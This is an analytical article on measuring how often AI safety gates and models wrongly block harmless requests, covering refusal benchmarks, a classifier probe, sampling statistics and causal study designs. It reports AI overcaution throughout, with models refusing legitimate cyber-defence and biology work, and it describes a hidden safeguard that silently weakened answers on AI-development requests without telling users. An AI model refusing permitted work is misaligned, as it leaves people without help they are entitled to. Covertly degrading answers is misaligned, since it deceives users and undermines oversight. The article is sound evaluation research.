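*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) used benign instructions paired with harmful ones, instead of collecting prompts that models had already refused. The 72 models refused 11.9% of the benign instructions on average, and 44 of them refused less than 10%. The gap from Health-ORSC-Bench is in the direction one would expect from this difference in selection, but the tasks also differed, so selection alone can't be assumed to explain it.

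Pairing also makes results easier to interpret, as RefusalBench shows. Weidener and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks. One task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. In the benign version the target is an ordinary human protein, in the borderline version it comes from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and in the riskiest version it is a bacterial toxin. The benchmark also includes 15 prompts that a model should refuse, to test whether it refuses anything at all.

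According to the *RefusalBench* website, nine models refused those 15 prompts at least 95% of the time. The same nine refused the benign prompts between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Kimi K2.6) of the time. Kimi K2.6 would look very safe in a test with only dangerous prompts, but it refused nearly everything. The main limitation is that the prompts follow templates and the benign label comes from a database entry, so the rates may not hold for the messier questions that biologists ask.

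### Requests from a cyber defence competition

Requests from real work aren't artificially worded, and their context can help show whether they were harmless. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised the event, so the researchers treated every request as legitimate and every refusal as wrongful.

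The researchers tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Together, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The refusal rate was highest, at 43.8%, for system hardening, which means closing off weak points in a system's settings. It was 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. The models refused no requests for log analysis.

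Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 attack terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The researchers describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the groups contained different requests, so some of the gap may come from the tasks rather than the words. A statistical model that used a numerical summary of the whole request predicted refusals much better than one that used only the presence of attack terms or a mention of authorisation. This suggests that the refusals depended on more than a list of forbidden words.

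Students who stated their authorisation, for example by saying they were on the "blue team" of defenders, were refused more often. The refusal rate was 21.8% for their requests and 11.6% for the others. To check whether these students were asking for riskier things, the researchers had the requests rewritten without the authorisation but with the same technical content. The rate fell to 13.7%, which is better evidence than the first comparison that the wording mattered. Attackers often pretend to have permission, so models may have learned to treat any mention of it as a warning sign.

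The rewrites weren't perfect, though. In the published example, a student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, "to train our cyber athletes". The rewrite changed the purpose to improving "our skills". An attacker could use the same tool, so calling the request harmless relies on trusting the student.

The study's weakest point is how it detected refusals. The researchers searched replies for phrases such as "I'm unable to" and "could be used for". Three of the researchers then labelled 200 replies by hand. The phrase search marked 50% of these as refusals, while a majority of the three labellers marked only 35%, and the two methods agreed on 80%. The search therefore wrongly flagged 35 replies and missed five refusals.

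The sample of 200 replies does not clearly support Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their published rates are upper bounds. They say they chose the replies at random, but 100 were flagged as refusals, and a random sample from data with a 12.2% refusal rate should have about 24. They may have taken half the sample from flagged replies and half from unflagged ones. In that case, the corrected overall rate would still be about 12%, because refusals missed in the much larger unflagged group would offset the false alarms. But if the same error rates held for system hardening, its rate would fall from 43.8% to about 31%.

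Some of the most striking figures probably come from very few requests. The paper doesn't give the number of requests for each task. It reports a 50% refusal rate for requests that had both an attack term and a statement of authorisation. Judging from the other percentages, that group seems to have had only about ten requests.

The paper also announces a comparison between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but reports no result. This would have been the study's only evidence on whether refusals made the defence worse. We can't infer current models' refusal rates from the 2024 models, although the Hugging Face lockout shows that defenders still met this kind of refusal in July 2026.

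### A probe of Claude Fable 5 with exam questions

A much smaller test has some features worth copying. In June 2026 a pseudonymous tester published *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. The tester sent the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects to Fable 5 and, as a control, to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 blocked 43, and Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

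| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5 | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 80% to 100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 48% to 89% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 36% to 80% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 30% to 75% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 20% |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% to 8% |
| All subjects | 43 of 120 | 28% to 45% |

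The control is the best part of the design. The tester sent both models the same questions through the same software, so the blocks probably came from Fable 5's safeguards and not from a fault in the test. The mathematics and philosophy questions showed that the gate wasn't blocking everything, but it did block a question about natural selection in giraffes. Each outcome was either an answer or an error message, so there could be no dispute about how to label it. The tester also warned that the operator could change the classifier at any time, as Anthropic did in August.

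The overall rate of 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects. A test with only high-school biology would have given 100%, and one with only mathematics would have given 0%. The first 15 questions in a list aren't a random sample, and few people ask a leading model to answer exam questions with a single letter.

The biology blocks count as a misfire in the probe, but Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. If that intention counts as the policy, most of these blocks were policy false positives. Anthropic also reported very low over-refusal rates for the model at launch. Both results can be right, because Anthropic's rates covered how the model handled areas such as user wellbeing and bias, while a separate classifier blocked the probe's biology questions.

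### How far a small count can be trusted

The intervals in the table allow for luck in which questions a tester happened to pick. For x blocks in n requests, a common choice is the Wilson interval, which works well even when n is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%:

centre = (x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84)

half-width = 1.96 / (n + 3.84) × √( x(n − x)/n + 0.96 )

The centre of the interval is roughly the block rate the tester would have found with two more blocks and two more passes. This adjustment helps keep the tester from drawing an overconfident conclusion from a small sample. For 43 blocks in 120 requests, the centre is 36.3% and the half-width is 8.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 28% to 45%.

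The probe's first listed finding is that the classifier blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions, 15 of 15 compared with 11 of 15. But the intervals for the two rates overlap, and if the true rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten. The difference may be real, but 15 questions per subject are too few to show it. The results show much more clearly that the classifier blocked biology far more often than mathematics.

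A count of zero blocks is the easiest to misread. If a gate blocks a share p of harmless requests, the chance that it blocks none of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After zero blocks in n trials, any rate up to roughly 3/n is therefore plausible. The control model's 0 in 120 is consistent with a rate of up to about 2.5%, and the 0 in 15 for computer security with a rate of up to about 20%. (The Wilson formula gives slightly higher limits because it is two-sided.) If the invented assistant's gate blocked none of 300 harmless requests chosen at random, it could still be blocking 1% of all harmless requests, or about 10,000 a month.

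All of this assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. RefusalBench sent each of its 47 benign prompts to each model five times, for 235 trials per model. If a model always treats the same prompt the same way, the test has only 47 independent trials, and zero refusals would rule out only rates above about 6.4%, rather than the 1.3% limit for 235 independent trials.

The same problem arises when a study uses a few models to represent a whole company. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than through the others. The 95% interval was 15 to 30 when they accounted for repeated prompts, but 6 to 78 when they accounted for the small number of models.

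A tester can use the same formula to decide how many requests to send. Sending 500 randomly chosen harmless requests to the invented assistant should produce about ten blocks, which gives an interval of 1.1% to 3.6%, or about 11,000 to 36,000 wrongful blocks a month. With 5,000 requests and 100 blocks, the interval narrows to 1.6% to 2.4%. A larger sample does not correct wrong labels. If 1% of the requests labelled harmless were actually harmful and the gate stopped them all, half of those 100 blocks would be correct.

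## Counting wrongful blocks in live use

An operator can estimate how often its gate errs by recording every decision the gate makes, having people judge a random sample and scaling up the result. Because the sample comes from the operator's own traffic, it doesn't have to guess how common each kind of request is. This method works well for measuring wrongful blocks but poorly for measuring missed harms.

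### What to log

The operator should log every request, whether the gate passed or blocked it, because nobody can sample unrecorded requests. Each entry should hold the time, the request's text, the gate's version, the layer that acted, that layer's score or reason, and what the user finally received. It should also hold codes that link requests from the same session and the same account without naming the user.

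The version matters because gates change quickly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and changed one of its safeguards two days later. The model returned after the export controls with a new classifier, and Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August the company replaced the biology classifier. A block rate averaged over that summer would combine different gates and would not be the rate of any one of them.

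The June change also shows why the log should record what each layer did. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the model's original system card, the safety report that Anthropic publishes with each release. According to the card, if someone asked for help with developing leading language models, the safeguards would make Fable 5's answers less effective, for example by altering the prompt. The model would not refuse or fall back, and the user would not be told. Anthropic apologised after an outcry. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company promised to make these requests visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and to give developers a reason for each refusal.

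Anthropic defended hiding the safeguard by arguing that people can probe a visible one for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and make very few mistakes. That may be true, but users couldn't check it, because people who don't know a safeguard acted can't report an error. A count of fallbacks would also have missed these cases.

The same block can also affect users differently. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's own apps automatically passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Developers who sent requests from their own software got only a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback. A log that records only "blocked" would not show which users still got an answer.

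Reviewers also need the text of the requests, which operators may not keep for long. Fable 5's users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's replies for 30 days. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let eligible customers choose not to have their data kept until it could offer storage that the customer controls. A sample drawn from stored requests would probably leave those customers out, and their block rate could differ from that of other users.

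### Reviewing a random sample

The operator draws one random sample from the blocked requests and another from the passed ones, mixes them, and removes any sign of which were blocked. Reviewers then label each request as they would label a test prompt.

In the invented example, the gate blocks 20,186 requests in a month. Reviewers check 1,000 of them and find 9 harmful, which leaves 991 harmless:

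estimated wrongful blocks = 20,186 × 991 / 1,000 ≈ 20,000

The Wilson interval for the harmful share runs from about 0.5% to 1.7%, so the number of wrongful blocks lies between roughly 19,840 and 20,090. The true figure is 19,996. A thousand reviews are therefore enough to estimate the number of wrongful blocks to within about 1%. They give a much less precise estimate of how many harmful requests the gate stopped, which could be from about 95 to 345.

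The gate also passes 979,814 requests. Suppose reviewers check 2,000 of those and find nothing harmful. By the rule for zero counts, the harmful share could be as high as 3 / 2,000, or 0.15%, which would mean up to about 1,470 missed harms, though the true number is 10. From these two samples, the operator couldn't tell whether its gate stops 95% of harmful requests or about 11%.

Reviewing more requests helps very slowly. A sample of 2,000 has about a 2% chance of including any of the ten missed harms. To find one on average, reviewers would have to read about 98,000 requests, which would take one person around 80 working weeks at two minutes per request.

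Reviewers' mistakes make this worse. If they wrongly label 1% of harmless requests as harmful, they will record about 20 false missed harms among the 2,000 passed requests, which will become about 9,800 when scaled up. Among the blocked requests, the same error rate would roughly double the estimate of harm stopped but lower the estimate of wrongful blocks by only 1%. A second reviewer who knows the subject should therefore check every request that the first marks as harmful.

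Sampling more heavily where missed harms are likely takes less work than reading everything. Suppose 5,000 of the invented assistant's passed requests scored just below the threshold, and eight of the ten missed harms are among them. Reviewing 2,000 of them should turn up about three, and each one found represents 2.5 in that group. Some real gates produce a group like this. Anthropic screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic for cyber misuse with a probe that uses little compute and reads the model's internal activity, then sends what the probe flags to a separate classifier. Requests that the probe flagged and the classifier let through would be a good place to look for missed harms.

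This still won't find harmful requests disguised well enough to get a low score. Staged attacks by testers are a better way to look for those, although they show how often known tricks work, not how often people use them.

### Requests, sessions, users and topics

Comparing wrongful blocks between gates requires a rate, and the rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. All the rates below could describe the invented gate's 19,996 wrongful blocks.

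| Denominator | Rate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 2% blocked | None |
| Sessions of 5 harmless requests | 10% include a block | Blocks fall at random |
| People who send 20 harmless requests a month | 33% meet a block | Blocks fall at random |
| Automated jobs of 100 harmless requests | 87% include a block | Blocks fall at random |
| Harmless requests that mention something alarming | 50% blocked | All blocks fall on these requests, which are 4% of harmless traffic |

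The rates for sessions, people and jobs come from 1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of requests. This formula is accurate only if blocks fall at random, and real blocks don't. A toxicologist may be blocked every day while most people are never blocked. The share of users affected is then much lower than 33%, even though the gate blocks just as many requests. An operator who wants to know how many people its gate affects has to count them from the log, because that number can't be calculated from the rate per request alone.

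Rates per session don't show how much of a session was blocked. A session with one block in a hundred requests counts the same as one in which the gate blocked every request. However, retries don't inflate these rates. If the gate blocks a question and three rewordings of it, that adds four blocked requests but only one blocked session.

The rate per topic is the most useful for someone deciding whether to rely on the assistant for a particular job. It is also the least likely to fall when the gate hasn't improved. If some toxicologists give up on the assistant, the rates per request and per session will both fall, and the operator may think the gate has improved. The share of toxicology questions it blocks would stay the same, as long as the remaining toxicologists ask the same kinds of questions as those who left.

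### Complaints and appeals

Complaints cost less to collect than reviews, and they can reveal kinds of mistakes nobody had thought to look for. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) mentions users of Fable 5 whose sessions stopped partway through a task, which a test of single questions would not have found. But complaints are a bad way to count wrongful blocks, because people complain only if they notice the block, think it was a mistake and believe complaining is worth the trouble.

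If people notice half of the invented assistant's 19,996 wrongful blocks and complain about one in twenty of those, the operator will receive about 500 complaints. If the operator then announces every block and people notice them all, complaints will double to about 1,000 even if the gate makes no more mistakes. Complaints can therefore rise after a change that helps users.

Some people leave without complaining to the operator. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). The operator can estimate how many wrongful blocks go unreported by checking how many of the 991 harmless blocked requests in its sample led to a complaint. If 25 did, there are about 40 wrongful blocks for each complaint. That ratio will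 go out of date whenever the notices or the complaint form change.

Account bans have a better record because users can formally appeal them. Anthropic overturned about one in ten appealed bans in the first half of 2026. If every overturned ban was wrongful and no other ban was, 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans were wrongful. If unappealed bans were wrongful as often as appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million, nearly 30 times as many. Neither assumption is believable, and we can't tell from the appeals where the true number lies between these estimates. Reviewers presumably know that the company has already banned the account, which may make them more likely to uphold the ban.

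A small random review would be more informative than all of these appeals. If reviewers checked 1,000 bans chosen at random and found 50 of them wrongful, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrongful bans would be 3.8% to 6.5%, or about 435,000 to 745,000 bans. Reviewers could separately report any accounts they couldn't judge from the records.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Fable 5 is the best public case of a developer knowingly accepting a very high number of wrongful blocks and then reducing it. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could help someone make a biological weapon in ways they couldn't find anywhere else. Legitimate medical work can also involve dangerous material, as in making live vaccines or developing the blood-pressure drug captopril, which involved compounds from snake venom. People who want to do harm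 can use this overlap to pass off their work as research.

The block rates published in June vary widely, although they all describe the safeguards at launch. Anthropic supplied the per-session rate, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collected the others from outside testers.

| Denominator | Share blocked or handed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Tasks in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | About 8% |
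| Questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 9% |
| Tasks in Agents' Last Exam | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible, but they imply that fewer than about 5% of sessions involved biology, if the classifier blocked almost every biology query and fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. Biologists ran into the safeguards all the time, but someone who used Fable 5 for spreadsheets might never have triggered them. The per-session rate also came from early data that counted only fallbacks, so it would not have included the hidden safeguard on AI development.

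The blocks made the model's benchmark scores hard to interpret. Vals AI tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that are almost certainly harmless. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards blocked, the score was 93.18%, in second place. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place. The difference of almost 38 percentage points comes from blocked questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the safeguards must have blocked at least that share of the test.

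The number of wrongful blocks was very high, but anyone with the fallback switched on probably lost little, because the older model usually answered correctly. Developers without the fallback got no answer to the blocked questions. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many subjects, the two ways of scoring gave 75.14% and 74.92%, so a developer who looked only at that index would have had no warning about science questions.

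Harder tasks may show a larger loss. In Agents' Last Exam, which sets long jobs for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it carried out alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% for tasks on which Opus 4.8 took over. Some of that gap could come from differences between the tasks, since the safeguards mostly interrupted scientific ones. The combined pass rate was 22.0%. If every task counted equally, that would mean Opus 4.8 took over on about 15% of them, not the published 35%, so the published figures probably don't all use the same denominator.

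### The August revision and what an 85% fall can mean

In August 2026 Anthropic announced a new biology classifier. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

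Most of the improvement was meant for everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and for clinical tasks. Dual-use requests, including those on toxicology, still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A pharmacist's question about an antidote could go to either model, since it is both clinical and toxicological. The weaker model was by then Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so each remaining fallback probably harmed the user less than before, but a count of fallbacks doesn't measure that change.

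The 85% figure also doesn't measure how many of the fallbacks were wrongful, before or after. Harmful requests are usually rare, so harmless requests probably triggered nearly all of the fallbacks that disappeared, but that is an inference from base rates, not a measurement.

The 85% cut also doesn't show whether more harm got through. Suppose the invented assistant's operator also cuts its blocks by 85%, from 20,186 to about 3,030. If the gate still stops all 190 harmful requests, wrongful blocks fall to about 2,840 and the number of missed harmful requests stays at 10. If it stops 85% fewer harmful requests as well, that number rises to about 171. The operator could announce the same 85% cut in both cases. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which makes the second case less likely for Fable 5, but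 that statement doesn't give a missed-harm rate.

The operator can check this with a fairly small review by running the same stored requests through the old and new gates and sampling only those that the old gate blocked and the new one passes. In the invented example, there are about 17,160 of these if the new gate blocks nothing that the old one passed. In the bad case, a sample of 1,000 should contain about nine harmful requests. If reviewers find none, the new gate probably lets through no more than about 50 extra harmful requests a month. This limit is much tighter than the 1,470 from sampling all passed requests because the reviewers read only newly passed ones. It doesn't account for people who change their methods once they notice that the gate is looser.

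The harm from the blocks may have fallen by much less than 85%. The easiest blocks to remove safely are those on everyday questions, which an older model can usually answer well. Researchers working on viruses or toxins, who probably lose the most from a weaker model, were still blocked in August. If blocking their requests caused most of the harm, removing 85% of fallbacks would have removed only a small part of it.

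### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Axios reported that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions. This is probably the August reduction rather than a second one, so applying the 85% twice would likely overstate the decline.

The main changes were in cybersecurity, where Anthropic said the new safeguards blocked 60% fewer false positives. It attributed part of this to a change in the rules, which now let anyone use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. The gate was supposed to block that work under the old rules, so those blocks had not been false positives by the company's own definition. Anthropic therefore seems to have counted the old gate's errors under the new rules. This is a reasonable way to show what users gained, but it doesn't show how much more accurate the classifier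 became. To measure that, an operator would have to score both versions against one fixed set of rules.

According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic sampled real cyber-related sessions from two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to classify which were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Using older models' traffic was a good choice, because people whom Fable 5 kept blocking may have stopped sending it such work. The older models' users may still differ from Fable 5.1's. The grader also applied Anthropic's policy, so the result provides little information about policy false positives. The system card acknowledges that some of these remain. For example, Fable 5.1 blocks all searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, although people sometimes have innocent reasons for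 them.

Anthropic also tested the classifiers on examples of harmful cyber requests, and Fable 5.1's flagged essentially all of them. This is reassuring about the kinds of misuse in the test. But once a gate flags essentially every request in a test, that test can't show whether the next version is better. It also doesn't measure how many harmful requests get through in live use.

Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so the gap between their scores on a given test shows how much the safeguards lower performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards acting on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If so, the safeguards wrongly blocked harmless tasks and kept some from being completed,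 which a fallback rate alone can't show.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. It blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), and Anthropic says the new model's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. The three reductions can't be multiplied to estimate how many of the original wrongful blocks remain, because the 85% refers to biology fallbacks, the 60% to false positives in cybersecurity and the 55% to blocked requests.

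## Estimating what a wrongful block changes for people

The invented assistant's gate wrongly blocks about 20,000 requests a month. To estimate how much harm this does, the operator has to compare what happened to the people it blocked with what would have happened if the gate had passed their requests (the counterfactual).

Suppose 80% of these people would have finished their task after a pass, and 62% finish it after a block. Then:

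lost tasks = wrongful blocks × (share who finish when passed − share who finish when blocked) = 20,000 × (0.80 − 0.62) = 3,600

Counting every block as a lost task would give more than five times the true loss. Counting only the 7,600 people who didn't finish would still give more than twice the true loss, because about 4,000 of them would have failed even with an answer.

The 3,600 is a net loss. A block may lead a few people to ask a colleague who knows more than the assistant, and they then finish a task they would otherwise have got wrong. If 400 people gained this way, 4,000 must have lost, and we can't work out the size of either group from the two percentages. The 3,600 also leaves out people who finished late or badly.

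### Outcomes that nobody observes

An operator can measure the 62% by following up with people after a block. The 80% is harder to measure, because nobody can observe what those people would have done with an answer.

*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gave this difficulty its name. In its bail example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases them, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem while advising a company that made very small loans. The company could use its records of how past loans turned out to test a stricter approval rule, but not a looser one, because the additional people a looser rule would approve had never received a loan.

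In the lending example, D'Amour can ignore what happens after a refusal because the only outcome of interest is whether a borrower would repay. When a safety gate blocks a request, some people still finish their task and others don't, so a study has to measure what happens after a block as well as estimate what would have happened if the request had passed.

Without further assumptions, anywhere from 0% to 100% of blocked people might have finished their tasks if the gate had let their requests through. The invented gate's blocks could therefore have reduced the number of finished tasks by as many as 7,600 or increased it by as many as 12,400. Narrowing that range requires either an experiment or a good reason to think that some blocked and passed requests are comparable.

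*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of answers when the decision-maker, such as a judge, saw information missing from the records. For an exact estimate, it requires records of everything that affected both the decision and the outcome, and some chance of either decision for every kind of case. A gate's operator can usually meet the first condition by logging everything the gate read. But a gate with a fixed threshold blocks every request that scores above it, so those requests have no chance of passing. Most of the designs below either create such a chance or find one that already exists.

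People whose requests passed are a poor stand-in for people who were blocked, because most of their requests are easier. If 90% of them finish their task, the raw gap between them and the blocked group is 28 points, and the estimate comes to 5,600 lost tasks, which is 2,000 too many. The raw gap can also be too small, as when a gate mostly blocks specialists who would have finished more often than average.

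### What to record about each person

Every design needs outcome data, meaning records of what happened to people after the gate blocked or passed their requests. The gate's own log contains only part of this data.

| What to record | How to collect it | Privacy limit |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the request | Ask one optional question, or have reviewers infer it from the session | The purpose can reveal an illness or an employer's secret, so store a broad category |
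| What the person did next | Check the log for rewording, retries, a change of topic or silence | The log ends at the operator's own service, and tracking people elsewhere would be intrusive |
| Whether they finished the task, and how well | Ask a few days later, and have experts grade a sample of the work without knowing who got a block | People must agree to share their work |
| Time taken | Combine the log's timestamps with the person's own estimate | Exact times can identify someone, so keep only the durations |
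| Substitute used | Read the name of any fallback model from the log, and ask about other models, colleagues and books | Some people will have used a tool their employer forbids, so employers must not see individual answers |
| Results for affected parties | Ask an institution, such as a hospital, to count delays and errors in its own records | Patients never agreed to the assistant's terms, so only totals should leave the hospital |

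The last row is the hardest to fill in and may matter most. If the pharmacist's hospital treats a poisoned child an hour late, the assistant's operator does not have the hospital's record of the delay.

Existing studies of automated systems show how much researchers can do without looking at individuals. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) studied Facebook comments in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*. They removed identifying details, analysed the data only in aggregate and did not view any individual's records. British hospital researchers anonymised all the data for *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* to comply with National Health Service rules and the GDPR, the European data protection law.

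Full anonymity makes follow-up impossible because researchers can't send surveys to people they can't identify. As a compromise, a study can give each participant a random code and have someone outside the research team hold the list that links codes to accounts, then delete it when follow-up ends. Researchers should also avoid publishing results for very small groups, since a question about a rare disease may identify the only patient in town who has it.

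### Passing some blocked requests at random

The most direct way to learn what would have happened without the block is to let a small random sample of blocked requests through. Card fraud systems offer a model. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, tells its customers that they cannot know which blocked payments would have been fraudulent. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains how Stripe estimated this for its own fraud system.

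In Manapat's made-up example, the system scores a million payments and would normally block the 100,000 that score above 50. It lets 5% of those through at random, and 4,000 of these 5,000 payments turn out to be fraudulent. Each one stands for 20, so about 80,000 of the high-scoring payments are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below 50, so the threshold catches about 89% of all fraud. Passing 5% at every score wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent, so Manapat prefers to pass more of those near the threshold and almost none at the top. Each passed payment then counts as one divided by its chance of passing, so a payment that had a 20% chance counts as five.

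A safety gate needs stricter conditions than a fraud filter. A company can set a limit on the fraud losses it will accept, such as the $10,000 a month Manapat imagines, but nobody can cap the damage from a pathogen. If the invented assistant let through a thousand of its blocked requests at random, about nine would be harmful. The operator should therefore draw only from borderline requests where even a mistake would do little harm, such as questions about the side effects of common medicines, and keep blocking everything else. The results will then apply only to the low-risk group, because weighting cannot correct for requests that never pass.

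The operator should also sample accounts rather than single requests, because someone who is blocked can resend the question until it gets through. It should only remove blocks, so that people in the comparison group get what they would have got anyway. Adding a block could hurt someone like the pharmacist. Both groups need the same follow-up.

Such a trial doesn't have to be large. Suppose the operator randomly allows or blocks low-risk requests, follows up with 1,000 people from each group, and finds that 80% of those allowed and 62% of those blocked finished their task. The 95% interval for the difference is about 14 to 22 percentage points. Across 20,000 blocks, that would be 2,800 to 4,400 lost tasks, provided that the low-risk requests are typical of the rest. They may not be, because a toxicologist whose question is too risky to include could lose more from a block than someone asking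 about aspirin.

### Rolling out a new threshold in stages

An operator that plans to loosen its gate anyway can study the effects by loosening it for some accounts before others, in random order, and comparing people who already have the new threshold with people still waiting for it. Engineers often release software to a small share of users first to catch faults. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends this for safety-critical systems, but only after tests on stored data and a period in which the new system runs without affecting anything. A staggered rollout also randomizes who gets the change first, which makes the groups comparable.

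Comparing all requests under the old threshold with all requests under the new one has very little chance of finding an effect. Suppose the invented assistant's new threshold removes half of its wrongful blocks, so that 1% of harmless requests are no longer blocked. If removing a block raises the chance that the person finishes the task by 18 percentage points, the overall share of finished tasks rises by only 0.18 points. The operator would need hundreds of thousands of requests in each group to detect that reliably. It can instead run both thresholds on every request and follow up only the requests for which they give different results. Among these, the difference is the full 18 points, and about 100 requests in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

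The comparison is valid only if nothing else changes for just one of the groups and people can't switch to an account with the looser threshold. A staggered rollout is also no safer per person than a full one, because the accounts it includes get the same looser threshold.

If an operator changes the gate for everyone on the same day, researchers have to compare people before and after the change. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) used a version of this on ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. The researchers looked for an abrupt change in each user's behaviour when moderators removed a comment. They also used the varying delay before users heard from a moderator. They found with both methods that users broke the rules less afterwards. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the delay method won't work for a gate that acts instantly. A before-and-after comparison also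 picks up the effects of everything else that changed at about the same time. For example, a study that compared biologists' results with Fable 5 in June and September 2026 could not have separated the effect of the new biology classifier from that of the newer fallback model.

### Comparing requests just above and just below the threshold

Operators can sometimes estimate the effect of a block without changing the gate. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied an automatic system that scores Facebook comments for violence and incitement, hides those above one threshold and deletes those above a higher one. Comments that score just under a threshold are probably very similar to those just over it, so comparing what happens after each is almost like running a randomized experiment. This method is called a regression discontinuity design.

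Other systems and users' reports can also lead to a deletion, so crossing the threshold changes only the chance of deletion. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the jump in the outcome by the jump in that chance. Suppose crossing the invented gate's threshold raises the chance of a block from 5% to 95% and lowers the share of people who finish their task by 16.2 points. A block therefore lowers that share by 16.2 / 0.90 = 18 points.

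The Facebook data covered 412 million comments from the summer of 2022. First-time offenders posted about 4.6 fewer comments in the week after a deletion, compared with an average of 13 for people just under the threshold. Over four weeks, the estimated drop was about two comments and no longer distinguishable from zero. The fall in rule-breaking lasted longer. Most of these users had broken a rule, so the figures are of little use for estimating how people respond to a wrongful block. They do show why the length of follow-up matters, since a study that stopped after a week would have given a poor idea of how much people used the site a month later.

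For an AI gate, researchers should use only the first version of each request. If people reword a question until it scores just below the threshold, the group below will contain the most persistent users and will no longer be comparable to the group above. The estimate also depends on what happens to the comparison group. Facebook had already hidden the comments just below the deletion threshold, so the study measured the effect of deleting a comment instead of hiding it. Deleting a comment instead of leaving it visible could have a larger effect. Similarly, if an operator sends medium-scoring requests to a weaker model and refuses high-scoring ones, a comparison at the upper threshold will show only how much worse a refusal is than the weaker model's answer.

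The result applies only to requests that score near the threshold. When a vaccine researcher's harmless request scores far above it, there is no similar request that passed to compare it with.

### Running a new gate silently beside the old one

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the operator runs a new gate on live requests and records what it would have done, while the old gate keeps making the decisions. The trial changes nobody's answer, so it is safe even for dangerous topics. The chest X-ray researchers worked this way. Radiologists and other clinicians could not see the AI's output, so it did not influence patients' care.

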